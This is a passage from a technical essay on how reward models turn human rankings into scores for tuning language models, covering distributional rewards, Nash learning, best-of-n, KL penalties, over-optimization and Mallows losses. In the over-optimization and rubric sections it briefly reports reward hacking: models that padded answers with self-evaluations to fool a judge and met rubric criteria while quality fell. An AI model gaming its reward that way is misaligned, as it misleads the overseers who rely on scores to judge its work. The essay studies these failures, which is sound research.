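| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

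The improvement comes entirely from the caution. Without it, both distributional models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The spreads were still informative. In the mean-and-spread version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but 53% for the pooled data. The experiment compared reward models' scores but didn't use them to tune a chatbot.

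Caution penalises any response that divides raters. That works well for harmful answers, but it would also penalise a response that mentions something a minority badly needs, such as the Pell Grant. The method can also miss disagreement, because it treats the scores of the two responses in a pair as independent, although one person judges both. In the example with A, B and C, equal spreads for all three responses would fit the pooled pairs perfectly, so the model could fit the data without reflecting the two groups.

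### A model that no other beats

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning, which drops the score. The developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the chance that a rater prefers the first. The developer then looks for a language model whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other language model. With a finite set of responses and no KL penalty, the result is a maximal lottery, which is voting theorists' term for a probability distribution over the responses that no other distribution beats on average.

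If one response beats every other by majority vote, as blue does in the colour example, the lottery always chooses it. If the preferences form a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among several responses. For the rock-paper-scissors preferences in the section on near-duplicates, it gives A and C about 42% each and B about 15%. Exact copies don't affect the other responses' probabilities, but Halpern and colleagues note that copies that differ even slightly can.

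Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a form of Nash learning called self-play preference optimization. The language model writes several responses, and each one's reward is its average chance of beating the others. This resembles a Borda count, except that the opponents come from the model's current output instead of a fixed dataset. In the colour example, all three colours are equally common at first, and red has the highest reward. Green loses most of its contests and becomes rarer. Once its share drops below 20%, blue's reward overtakes red's, so green, which nobody would choose, stops affecting the result.

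They compared reward-model tuning with self-play by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour. Each dataset had 2,048 simulated comparisons, and the tuning used no KL penalty. With only red and blue available, both approaches produced a model that almost always answered blue. When green was added, the reward-model copy switched to red, while the self-play copy stayed with blue. When the simulated preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, the reward-model copy settled on a single arbitrary colour, while the self-play copy gave each colour about a third of the time.

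These results match the theory, but the test was easy for self-play. Self-play used preference shares calculated directly from the data, while the other approach had to learn a reward model. The test also had only three possible answers, so neither approach had to generalise to unseen responses, which is the hard part of judging real text.

According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies probabilistic versions of Arrow's conditions, given some technical assumptions about people's preferences. But they can produce bad outcomes for minorities. The lottery always chooses blue, which 40% of the group rank last, and it would leave out the Pell Grant information just as a single score does. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a different goal, making each group's influence on the tuned model proportional to its size.

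### The case for keeping one score

A single score needs much less data than a preference model without constraints. For 100 responses to a prompt, a reward model has to learn 99 score differences, while the unconstrained model has to learn 4,950 separate pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, comparing A with B also helps predict how A will do against C. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, warn that preference data typically cover only a limited part of the possible prompts and response pairs, and that tuning can exploit a preference model's errors on the rest. Using a score also takes less computation, because finding the best of 100 responses takes 100 evaluations instead of thousands of comparisons.

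If Bradley-Terry holds for the pooled preferences, the extra work of Nash learning brings no benefit. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that Nash learning and a reward model then lead to the same response when fully optimised. In the example with A, B and C, both choose B. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert says that almost everyone still trains on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss in practice, but that combining many qualities into one number creates unavoidable trade-offs.

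How much harm those trade-offs do depends on the prompt. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives a formula in which pooling reduces people's welfare only where the pooled model systematically misrepresents raters' preferences and those preferences matter when people use the system. When raters agree on a factual question, there is little for a single score to misrepresent. The Pell Grant question meets both conditions.

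## How score errors reach the tuned model

A bettor can lose money on any wrong probability, because every horse has its own price. A tuned language model is less vulnerable to errors in a reward model's scores, because some of them never change its output, though others change it a great deal. The effect depends largely on whether developers use the scores to choose among finished responses or to tune the model itself.

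### Picking the best of several responses

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that it stays the same under any transformation that preserves this order, such as multiplying the scores by a positive constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise argues that a reward model doesn't need to predict comparison probabilities accurately if it puts responses in the right order.

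Best-of-n therefore avoids most of the damage from a wrong noise shape. In the earlier example with normal noise, the pair, list and best-of-3 losses gave different gaps between the good, middling and poor responses, but all three losses ranked the responses correctly. Errors that reverse the order still affect best-of-n, including those caused by near-duplicates or by a response that divides raters.

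Even rare reversals matter if they occur at the top of the ranking. Suppose a reward model orders responses perfectly, except that it puts a flawed 1% of them above all the others. It still gets at least 98% of random pairs right. Under best-of-n sampling, however, the user sees a flawed response 4% of the time when n = 4 and 63% of the time when n = 100. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n achieves the highest possible win rate when the reward model gets most pairs right and n is well chosen, but that a large n can still favour responses with undeservedly high scores.

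### What a KL penalty does to the scores

Tuning changes the probability of every response, so the gaps between scores matter too. With a KL penalty, the developer maximises the average score minus beta times the KL divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the starting one. The best possible tuned model, from which DPO is derived, is

P_tuned(i) = P_start(i) × exp(s_i / beta) / Z

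where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute s_i = beta × log(P_tuned(i) / P_start(i)) + beta × log Z into the objective. For any candidate model, the objective then equals beta × log Z minus beta times the candidate's KL divergence from P_tuned. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models are the same. Nothing in this argument requires the Plackett-Luce model, since it works for any set of scores.

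The formula implies that the odds between two responses are their starting odds multiplied by exp((s_i − s_j) / beta). Doubling every score therefore has the same effect as halving beta. Developers usually choose beta by trial and error, so they can correct a uniform stretch in the scores without knowing it exists. Changing beta can't correct an uneven stretch, because beta divides every gap by the same number.

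Suppose the starting model writes the good response 20% of the time, the middling one 30% and the poor one 50%. The table gives the tuned model's probabilities for the gaps that each loss produced in the example with normal noise, and for some rescaled versions of those gaps. The true gaps are equal, so the first row is correct.

| Scores | Gap, good to middling | Gap, middling to poor | Beta | Good | Middling | Poor |
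|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair loss | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1 | 0.593 | 0.270 | 0.137 |
| Pair loss, doubled | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2 | 0.593 | 0.270 | 0.137 |
| Pair loss, doubled | 2.38 | 2.38 | 1 | 0.862 | 0.120 | 0.018 |
| List loss | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1 | 0.586 | 0.267 | 0.147 |
| Best-of-3 loss | 1.18 | 1.56 | 1 | 0.616 | 0.284 | 0.100 |
| Best-of-3 loss | 1.18 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 0.565 | 0.304 | 0.131 |

The list loss causes an error of at most one percentage point. The best-of-3 loss makes the poor response too rare, which is not much of a problem in itself. Raising beta to 1.15 corrects the total gap between the good and poor responses but leaves the middling response 3.4 percentage points too common.

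These errors shrink as the penalty weakens. With a beta of 0.25, the good response gets 98.7% of the probability under either the pair or the best-of-3 scores, because the poor response has so little probability that its exact score no longer matters.

Stretching of the scores is harder to correct when it varies between prompts, because developers normally use one beta for all prompts. Bradley-Terry measures gaps in quality relative to the noise in raters' judgements. If raters are less consistent about poetry than about arithmetic, the same difference in quality will produce a smaller score gap for poetry, and the tuned model will improve less at poetry.

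### Large gaps between very good responses

Gaps between Bradley-Terry scores can also misrepresent how much better one response is than another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one response beats a reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Their odds of beating it are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so with a beta of 1, tuning multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. If the reference answer was already good, a reader would barely notice the difference between the two responses.

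Wang and colleagues replace each score s with log σ(s − s_ref), the logarithm of the chance of beating a reference answer whose score is s_ref. This reduces the factor from 10 to 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.01. They tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, they set the reference score at the 85th percentile of 64 responses from the starting model. At the same KL divergence, the transformed scores produced larger improvements than the raw ones. The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so it would make no difference to best-of-n. *InfAlign* (2024) argues that developers who plan to apply best-of-n after tuning should transform the scores used in tuning to suit it.

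### Matching the raters' shares

The KL penalty itself introduces a bias if the goal is for the tuned model to reflect how raters are divided. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this happens even with a perfect reward model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a brief answer to a thorough one, but the starting model writes the thorough one four times as often. With a beta of 1, the tuned model's odds for the brief answer are

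(1/4) × (0.6/0.4) = 0.375

so it gives the brief answer 27% of the time. A beta of about 0.23 would produce exactly 60%, but a prompt with different starting odds would need a different beta. With no penalty at all, the tuned model would always give the brief answer, even if only 51% of raters preferred it.

If the starting model almost never gives one of the answers, the tuned model will hardly ever give it either, whatever raters think. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. To look for it, they generated two responses to each prompt and compared the starting model's probabilities for them. In many pairs, nearly all the probability went to one response, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that length may be the cause, since a response's probability is a product over its tokens (words or word fragments) and shrinks as the response gets longer. The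 evidence for collapse is therefore weaker than it looks, because a particular long answer may be very improbable even if long answers as a group are common.

Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log P_tuned(i), which on average equals the entropy of the tuned model's responses and rewards variety. The best tuned model then becomes

P_tuned(i) = exp(s_i) / (sum of exp(s_j) over all responses j)

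The starting model no longer affects the tuned model. Xiao and colleagues prove that this is the only bonus with this result, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The bonus must have a weight of exactly one, so developers can no longer adjust beta to compensate for a stretched scale.

Tuning provably reaches this distribution however raters behave, but whether the distribution matches their preferences depends on their behavior. The right side of the formula is the Plackett-Luce chance of choosing response i from all possible responses. In the example with normal noise, matching the pair scores would produce the poor response 6.6% of the time, although raters put it first only 4.7% of the time. Near-duplicates cause a larger error: in the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer A to B, but when A appears in two wordings, preference matching gives A a total probability of (1.5 + 1.5)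 / (1.5 + 1.5 + 1) = 75%. Xiao and colleagues also derive bonuses for models that replace the exponential with another increasing function, but those models still make choice probabilities proportional to fixed weights, so they also assume IIA.

The basic version also failed on real text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and it is usually low for natural text. For OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, perplexity was about 7 after ordinary tuning and 2,344 after preference matching. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the new formula doesn't use the starting model to rule them out. Xiao and colleagues therefore used a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus to responses that the starting model gives a high enough probability and the KL penalty to the rest.

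The measure of mismatch is the KL divergence between the tuned model's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's preferences. The table gives the results behind the headline improvements of 29% and 41%.

| Model | Tuning | Mismatch | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | Conditional matching | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
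| OPT-1.3B | KL penalty | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B | Conditional matching | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

Conditional matching reduced the mismatch but more than doubled response length. Entropy also fell, even though the bonus is meant to raise it. The mismatch measure uses the reward model's preferences as its target, so it can't be used to tell whether the tuned model came closer to what people want.

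Removing the starting model has another drawback. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tuned three sizes of the Pythia language model to summarise posts, using an entropy bonus adjusted for length. At a learning rate where the KL penalty worked well, all three sizes learned to get high scores with bad summaries. At lower rates, the smallest and largest models trained stably, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still did not improve on its starting point. The KL penalty grows as a model drifts from its starting distribution, which limits the drift, whereas the entropy bonus grows as the model's responses become less probable. They ran each setting only once, so the differences between sizes may be partly luck. The conditional version keeps the KL penalty for unlikely responses, which might prevent some of this drift, but Çağatan and Akgün did not test it.

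### Why errors at the top matter most

Tuning against a reward model often improves responses at first and then makes them worse, even as their scores keep rising. This is called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented it in 2023 by comparing the trained reward model with a separate "gold" model that stood in for human judgement. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), over-optimization appears with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in DPO, sometimes before the model has gone through its training data once.

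The problem persists in recent work. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on feedback from a gold model with 70 billion. They derived a formula that relates the tuned model's quality to the amount of preference data and the distance from the starting model. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, for both best-of-n and tuning.

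Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why errors among the highest-scored responses do the most harm. They rate true quality from 0 to 1 and assume that the starting model's responses are spread evenly over that range. The reward model's scores have the same even spread but may put responses in the wrong order. If q(u) is the true quality of the response with score u, the tuned model's average quality is

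∫ q(u) × exp(u / beta) du / ∫ exp(u / beta) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The exponential gives high scores more weight as beta falls. The next table uses this formula to compare a perfect reward model with one that reverses the order of the worst 30% of responses and one that reverses the order of the best 30%.

| Beta | No errors | Worst 30% reversed | Best 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
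| 1 | 0.582 | 0.579 | 0.576 |
| 0.2 | 0.807 | 0.805 | 0.750 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.775 |
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.749 |
| 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.720 |

When beta is 1, both kinds of error do little harm, and about the same amount. With stronger tuning, errors at the bottom stop mattering, but errors at the top make quality peak and then decline, as in over-optimization.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea with rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. They refined each rubric by asking GPT-4.1 what distinguished two responses from a good model, or two from a better one.

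| | Pair from the good model | Pair from the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on low-quality pairs | 67.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy on high-quality pairs | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Win rate after tuning, general prompts | 33.5% | 36.8% |
| Win rate after tuning, health | 22.4% | 26.5% |
| Win rate after tuning, finance | 39.1% | 42.2% |

The rubrics that were more accurate at the top led to better tuned models, despite being slightly less accurate at the bottom. The differences are small, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, but they go the same way in all three areas. (Accuracy can fall below 50% because ties count as errors.)

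Over-optimization also requires that the model find the overrated responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified form of the usual training method, which raises the probability of responses that score above the model's current average. Errors in the scores of very improbable responses have little effect within a limited amount of training. Responses that score below the average generally lose probability, so exactly how low they score hardly matters. Underrating a mediocre response can even help, because the model might otherwise settle on it and take a long time to find a better one. Similarly, a bad but common response can slow training if its score is above average, even when it isn't the highest.

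Shang and colleagues turned this into a measure of reward-model accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if every response that should have lost scores below average. They tuned four small language models with 13 reward models each. Their measure usually predicted the gains from tuning better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4. Knowing where a reward model's errors lie therefore helps predict the gains, but leaves most of the variation in them unexplained.

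### Whether errors at the lower ranks reach the top

The racing formula is least accurate for the lower places, but a low rank doesn't always mean a bad response, and the formula's error can reach high scores in several ways. Tuning is least sensitive to the scores of bad responses, so the error would hardly matter if it affected only those. In the three-response example, nearly all the distortion does fall on the poor response.

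One way score errors reach the tuned model is through newer data. To limit over-optimization, developers can collect new rankings of responses from the partly tuned model. The last-placed response in such a ranking may be better than almost anything the starting model wrote. The list loss then distorts the score gaps between very good responses, although it should still order them correctly if the noise is normally distributed with equal spread.

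Comparisons with weak responses can also exaggerate the gaps between strong ones. If the noise is normal and two responses beat a reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, the better one would win a direct comparison about 78% of the time, or odds of 3.5 to 1. A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to their results against the reference would put the odds at 10 to 1, and tuning with a beta of 1 would favour the better response almost three times too strongly. Comparing strong responses with one another would correct most of this error.

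More generally, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) proves that if Bradley-Terry can't fit the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the developer sampled. Adding poor responses to the data can therefore change the scores of good ones. The effect should be small with normal noise, but it can be large when raters disagree, as in the example with three colours.

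The shape of the noise is thus unlikely to be the main cause of over-optimization. Over-optimization also occurs in gold-model experiments, where a single model supplies all the preferences, so it doesn't require differences in taste among raters either. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a case in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies, and the language model kept apologising until training collapsed. Changing the ranking formula's discount exponent would not fix that error. Nobody seems to have measured how much over-optimization would remain if a developer changed only the ranking formula.

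### Rewards that a program can check

Some training avoids learned preference scores. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one, and for code it can run tests. Developers also use checkable rewards for instructions with precise constraints, such as starting with a verb, and for agents that complete tasks with a definite outcome. This training uses no raters or rankings, so the Plackett-Luce model's errors can't affect it.

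The rewards can still be wrong. Shang and colleagues note that rewards for mathematics usually don't depend on the intermediate steps and are sometimes based on a misread answer, and that tests never cover everything a program should do. The spacing between rewards also matters. When Shang and colleagues trained a model to satisfy two constraints and gave half credit for meeting one, it sometimes learned to meet only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both could teach it to meet both.

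Even when outcomes can be checked, developers can ignore the size of the reward. In *Follow the Winners*, de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) train agents by repeatedly drawing small batches of past attempts and imitating the best few in each. Like best-of-n, this uses only the order, so stretching the rewards has no effect. On a box-pushing puzzle and on questions that require searching for information, it matched two standard methods that use the rewards' actual values. De Vries and colleagues assume IIA, which is safe here because numerical results determine the order, and adding another attempt can't change which of two scored higher.

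Programs can't check the outcome of many open-ended requests, such as for advice or a story. Rubrics extend checking to some of these requests, but they rely on a language model as the judge, and models in training learn to exploit that judge too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites models that padded their responses with long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge, and *RubricArmor* (2026) cites others that met a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their responses declined.

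## Reward models that loosen the ranking formula

When a program can't check an answer, developers must rely on judgements, but they can change the formula that turns rankings into scores. The smallest change adds one number for each stage of the ranking, as race forecasters do. The largest lets a response's score depend on the other responses in the set. Researchers have tried some of these changes on language models, mostly using rankings from a reward model's scores rather than from people.

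### A separate exponent for each stage

The race discount model raises win probabilities to an exponent at the later stages. A win probability is proportional to the exponential of a score, so for responses the exponent just multiplies the scores. Let γ_j be the exponent for stage j. Taking minus the logarithm of each stage's probability and adding up the stages gives

Discounted list loss = the sum of log[exp(γ_j s_j) + ... + exp(γ_j s_K)] − γ_j s_j over the stages j = 1 to K − 1

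The developer fixes γ_1 at 1, because doubling every score and halving every exponent would leave the loss unchanged. If all the exponents are 1, the new loss is the same as the ordinary list loss. The new loss drops the assumption that the odds between two responses stay the same from one stage to the next. Within a stage, the odds still depend only on the two scores. The correction adds K − 2 parameters to the model and almost no computation. In DPO, it amounts to using a smaller beta at the later stages of the loss.

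One starting point is to use Lo and Bacon-Shone's normal-noise exponents for a race with as many runners as there are responses. For five runners, the exponents are 0.69 for second place and 0.56 for third. In the earlier example with four responses scored 3, 2, 1 and 0, the four-runner exponents would reduce the penalty for mistakenly swapping the last two from 1 to 0.52.

However, an exponent that fixes the forecasts doesn't necessarily fix the scores. In the earlier example of a good, a middling and a poor response with normal noise, the discounted loss with unlimited rankings gives an exponent of about 0.66 for second place. The forecasts are then almost exact, with the poor response first 4.7% of the time and the middling one second behind the good one 73.6% of the time. But the true gaps between the scores are equal, and the discounted loss gives gaps of 1.18 and 1.56, while the ordinary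 list loss gave 1.19 and 1.11. Once second place has its own exponent, it barely constrains the scores, so the result is almost the same as training on winners alone.

The discounted loss recovers the true scores if the noise is Gumbel and raters are less attentive after their first choice. If the noise has a different shape, the loss only improves the forecasts. That is enough for a race forecaster, and it would also suit preference matching, where the goal is to reproduce the shares of first choices. A developer who wants the scores to measure quality evenly would do better with the pair loss, which has a single stage and needs no exponent.

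A search of papers published since 2025 found none that tested fitted stage exponents on a reward model. Roitman gives the list loss without these exponents, as do Rafailov and colleagues.

### Weights by rank and training on the top places

A developer can also multiply each stage's loss by a weight. *Modeling of Ordinal Random Variables via Softmax Regression* (Pav, 2025), the manual for the *ohenery* package, describes how to use both exponents and weights. Each place has its own weight, and a weight of zero makes the program ignore a place that nobody recorded.

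A weight of 0.5 makes a stage count half as much, but the model still predicts that stage as if its exponent were 1. Training can learn the exponents, because a wrong exponent makes the predictions worse, but it can't learn the weights, because setting them all to zero always gives the lowest loss. In the three-response example, a weight of about 0.44 on second place happens to make the two score gaps equal, but a developer could find it only if they already knew the true scores.

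Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, use weights in a loss that has no ranking probabilities at all. They assume that each response has a definite quality and that rankings follow it without error. A response's score, r, is beta times the log ratio, as in DPO. Each place except the last counts as preferred, with a weight that falls with rank, and each place except the first counts as rejected. In one version of the loss, called total variation, the weights for five responses add up to

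½ × [−0.40 σ(r_1) − 0.26 σ(r_2) − 0.07 σ(r_3) + 0.19 σ(r_4) + 0.54 σ(r_5)]

where σ is the logistic function. The response in last place has the largest weight of all, so this loss doesn't ignore the bottom of the ranking. It does limit the harm from any one mistake, because σ stays between 0 and 1. Haldar and colleagues prove that their losses preserve the true order, but the proof allows ties. This version is linear in each σ(r), so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model it would sort responses into just two groups, good and bad.

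They tuned several small models on rankings of five responses and had GPT-4.1 mini compare the tuned and untuned models' responses to 805 instructions. The table gives the tuned models' win rates. Reverse KL is another version of the same loss. The part after next in this section explains the Mallows method.

| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce DPO | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
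| Mallows | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| Reverse KL | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| Total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |

The new losses did better than Plackett-Luce on all four models, by wide margins on the three smaller ones. The rankings came from sorting responses by a reward model's scores, and Haldar and colleagues kept only those in which neighbouring scores were well apart. Sorting by fixed scores involves no noise and can't violate IIA, so the new losses can't have done better by describing raters' noise more accurately. They may be easier to train with.

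Haldar and colleagues also compared Plackett-Luce DPO with pairwise DPO, using the same number of training steps. They measured how well each tuned model's probabilities reproduced the order of the five responses. On Qwen 0.5B, the rank correlation was 0.031 before tuning, 0.100 after pairwise DPO and 0.113 after Plackett-Luce DPO, compared with 0.165 for reverse KL. Plackett-Luce DPO also had a slightly higher correlation than pairwise DPO on two other models. Since a ranking of five contains ten pairs, the pairwise run may have covered fewer rankings in those steps.

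The simplest way to limit errors in the lower places is to omit them. A top-m loss keeps only the first m stages of the list loss. *STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, keeps only the first stage. A top-m loss makes no assumption about the places it omits, but it still relies on IIA for the ones it keeps, so near-duplicates can still split the top places between them.

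*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) compared losses on Llama 3 8B, again using a reward model to rank the responses. GPT-4.1 mini judged the tuned models on two sets of test questions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' bias toward longer answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
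| DPO on all pairs implied by the top two of five | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| Plackett-Luce, best of five | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% |
| Plackett-Luce, top two of five | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% |

The second and fourth rows use the same rankings, and the stage-by-stage loss does 6 to 9 percentage points better, a much larger advantage than in earlier comparisons of lists and pairs. This may not be a fair test of splitting, though, because training on all the pairs also did worse than ordinary DPO, and extra comparisons from the same source shouldn't do that much harm. The training settings may have suited ordinary pairs but not the seven overlapping pairs from each ranking. Adding second place to the Plackett-Luce loss lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.2 points and barely changed the other two measures.

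### Normal noise and noise that varies

With normal noise, the loss for a pair is

−log Φ((s_j − s_k) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, response j beat response k, and each response's noise has a standard deviation of 1. This takes no more computation than Bradley-Terry. It drops the assumption of Gumbel noise, and therefore IIA, but still treats the noise on different responses as independent. The disadvantage is that mislabelled pairs have more influence. If the rejected response's score is higher by five standard deviations, the pair adds 8.5 to the normal loss but only about 6.0 to the logistic loss with the scores in equivalent units. A single careless click can therefore pull harder on a model that assumes normal noise.

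For whole rankings, the developer needs the chance that the performances fall in the observed order. Baker's method, adapted to scores where higher is better, works upwards from the last response. Let φ be the normal density and G_i(x) the chance that responses i to K fall in the right order with all of them below x. Then

G_K(x) = Φ(x − s_K)

G_i(x) = ∫ φ(u − s_i) × G_(i+1)(u) du, with u running from −∞ to x

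The value of G_1 for very large x is the probability of the ranking. With five responses and a grid of 200 points, computing it takes about 1,000 evaluations, while an ordinary five-dimensional grid would need 320 billion. Baker improves the accuracy by repeating the calculation with twice as many points and extrapolating from the two results. The method works for up to 70 or 80 competitors, far more than a rater would rank. For a handful of responses, it should need much less compute than running the reward model.

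*Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) identifies the Plackett-Luce assumption with what survival statistics calls proportional hazards. Under this assumption, the relative chances of two competitors finishing in the next instant never change. Reward models with normally distributed noise drop it, as the race models did.

The amount of noise can also vary between options. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) fits a normal model with a separate mean and spread for each of 50 outcomes. Its data are choices made by language models, which it uses to test whether their preferences change with context. Estimating the spreads is easier there than in a reward model, because the same outcomes appear repeatedly. A reward model has to predict the spread from the text, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean-and-spread version does.

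Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *MallowsPO*, let the noise vary by prompt. The simpler of their two losses is

−log σ(c × (r_winner − r_loser))

where c is larger for prompts on which raters should agree. This is DPO with a separate beta for each prompt. If 90% of raters prefer one response, the log-odds are 2.2. The fitted gap is then 1.6 on a prompt with c = 1.4 and 3.1 on a prompt with c = 0.7. This addresses the earlier problem of smaller gaps on prompts, such as poetry, where raters are less consistent.

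The developer has to know c but can't work it out from a single comparison per prompt. Chen and colleagues estimate it from the language model's uncertainty about each next word, and scale the estimates to average 1. The estimate is high for a question about the capital of Kentucky and low for one about getting over a fear, which is sensible. But next-word uncertainty can also come from there being many ways to word an answer that everyone would agree on, so the estimate is a rough measure of disagreement among raters.

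Chen and colleagues tuned Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and used GPT-4 to compare its responses with those from ordinary DPO. With the new loss, the model won between 50.7% and 57.7% of comparisons on similar prompts and between 53.3% and 56.0% on two other datasets. On Llama 3 8B, adding prompt-specific noise raised the length-controlled win rate from 42.6% to 43.1% for DPO and from 50.0% to 51.9% for SimPO, a variant of DPO. The standard errors are about 0.8 points, so the gain for DPO is too small to distinguish from chance. The paper leaves open why the method helps.

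### Models based on distance from a central ranking

Mallows models replace scores with one central ranking. Each unit of distance from the central ranking multiplies a ranking's probability by φ, a number between 0 and 1. A common measure of distance is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. A small φ means that raters mostly agree.

Tang and Feng use a less common distance, the reverse major index, because it gives simple formulas for choices from any set. An option's chance of being chosen is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of better options in the set. With φ = 0.5, the better of two responses wins two thirds of the time, whether it is slightly or far better. The model therefore drops the assumption that larger gaps in quality make choices more certain. It also drops IIA. If A is better than B, the odds of choosing A over B are 2 to 1 when they are the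 only options, but 4 to 1 when a response of intermediate quality is added.

When the middling response wins, the model with φ = 0.5 gives the poor response a 67% chance of coming second and the good response 33%. In the example with normal noise, the good response comes second 86% of the time when the middling one wins. This makes the model a much worse description of how people rank things than the Plackett-Luce model.

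The training loss avoids the worst of this, because it ends up as a weighted sum of comparisons. For the top two of five, it is −log φ times

4σ(r_2 − r_1) + σ(r_3 − r_2) + σ(r_4 − r_2) + σ(r_5 − r_2)

Each term is close to 0 when the scores agree with the ranking and close to 1 when they clearly disagree. (In the model itself, each term is exactly 0 or 1, but training needs a smooth function.) Tang and Feng estimate φ for each prompt from the language model's uncertainty, much as Chen and colleagues do. The next table gives their results on Llama 3 8B.

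| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| Mallows, pairs | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| Mallows, best of five | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows, top two of five | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |
| Mallows, top three of five | 41.1% | 52.6% | 37.7% |
| Mallows, top four of five | 39.9% | 51.1% | 37.4% |

Most of the improvement over DPO appears with pairs alone. Pairs have no lower places, so better modelling of second and third can't be the cause. A more likely cause is that the Mallows loss limits how much a single comparison can add. If the scores put the rejected response ahead by 8, DPO's loss is 8, while the corresponding Mallows term is 1. Tang and Feng likewise suggest that using only the order makes the method robust to noise and to a wrong model.

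Length also explains much of the gain. With the top two of five, the Mallows method beat DPO by 12.8 points on AlpacaEval, but by only 0.7 after the correction for length. On Gemma 2 9B, it led by 3.7 points before the correction and trailed by 2.4 after. On Mistral 7B, it still led by 6 points after the correction.

Tang and Feng suggest that using more than two places adds noise, because the order of the remaining responses is harder to judge. The length-controlled win rate falls by two points when the loss uses the top four places instead of the top two, well beyond its standard error of about 0.3, but the other two measures show no clear difference. A reward model ranked the responses, so tiredness can't explain the fall. Training took 2.3 hours with pairs and 3.5 hours with sets of five, regardless of how many places the loss used.

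### Responses that change each other's appeal

None of the corrections so far deals properly with near-duplicates or attraction effects. Even some methods built on economists' choice models keep IIA. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) trains a reward model on choices that include rejecting every response. A positive score therefore means that a response is better than none, but the choice probabilities still have Luce's form.

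Nested logit is the standard repair for the red and blue buses. The developer sorts the responses into groups of near-duplicates and lets each group share some of its noise. For a choice of one favourite,

P(group) is proportional to (sum of exp(s_i / τ) over the group)^τ

P(response i, given its group) is proportional to exp(s_i / τ)

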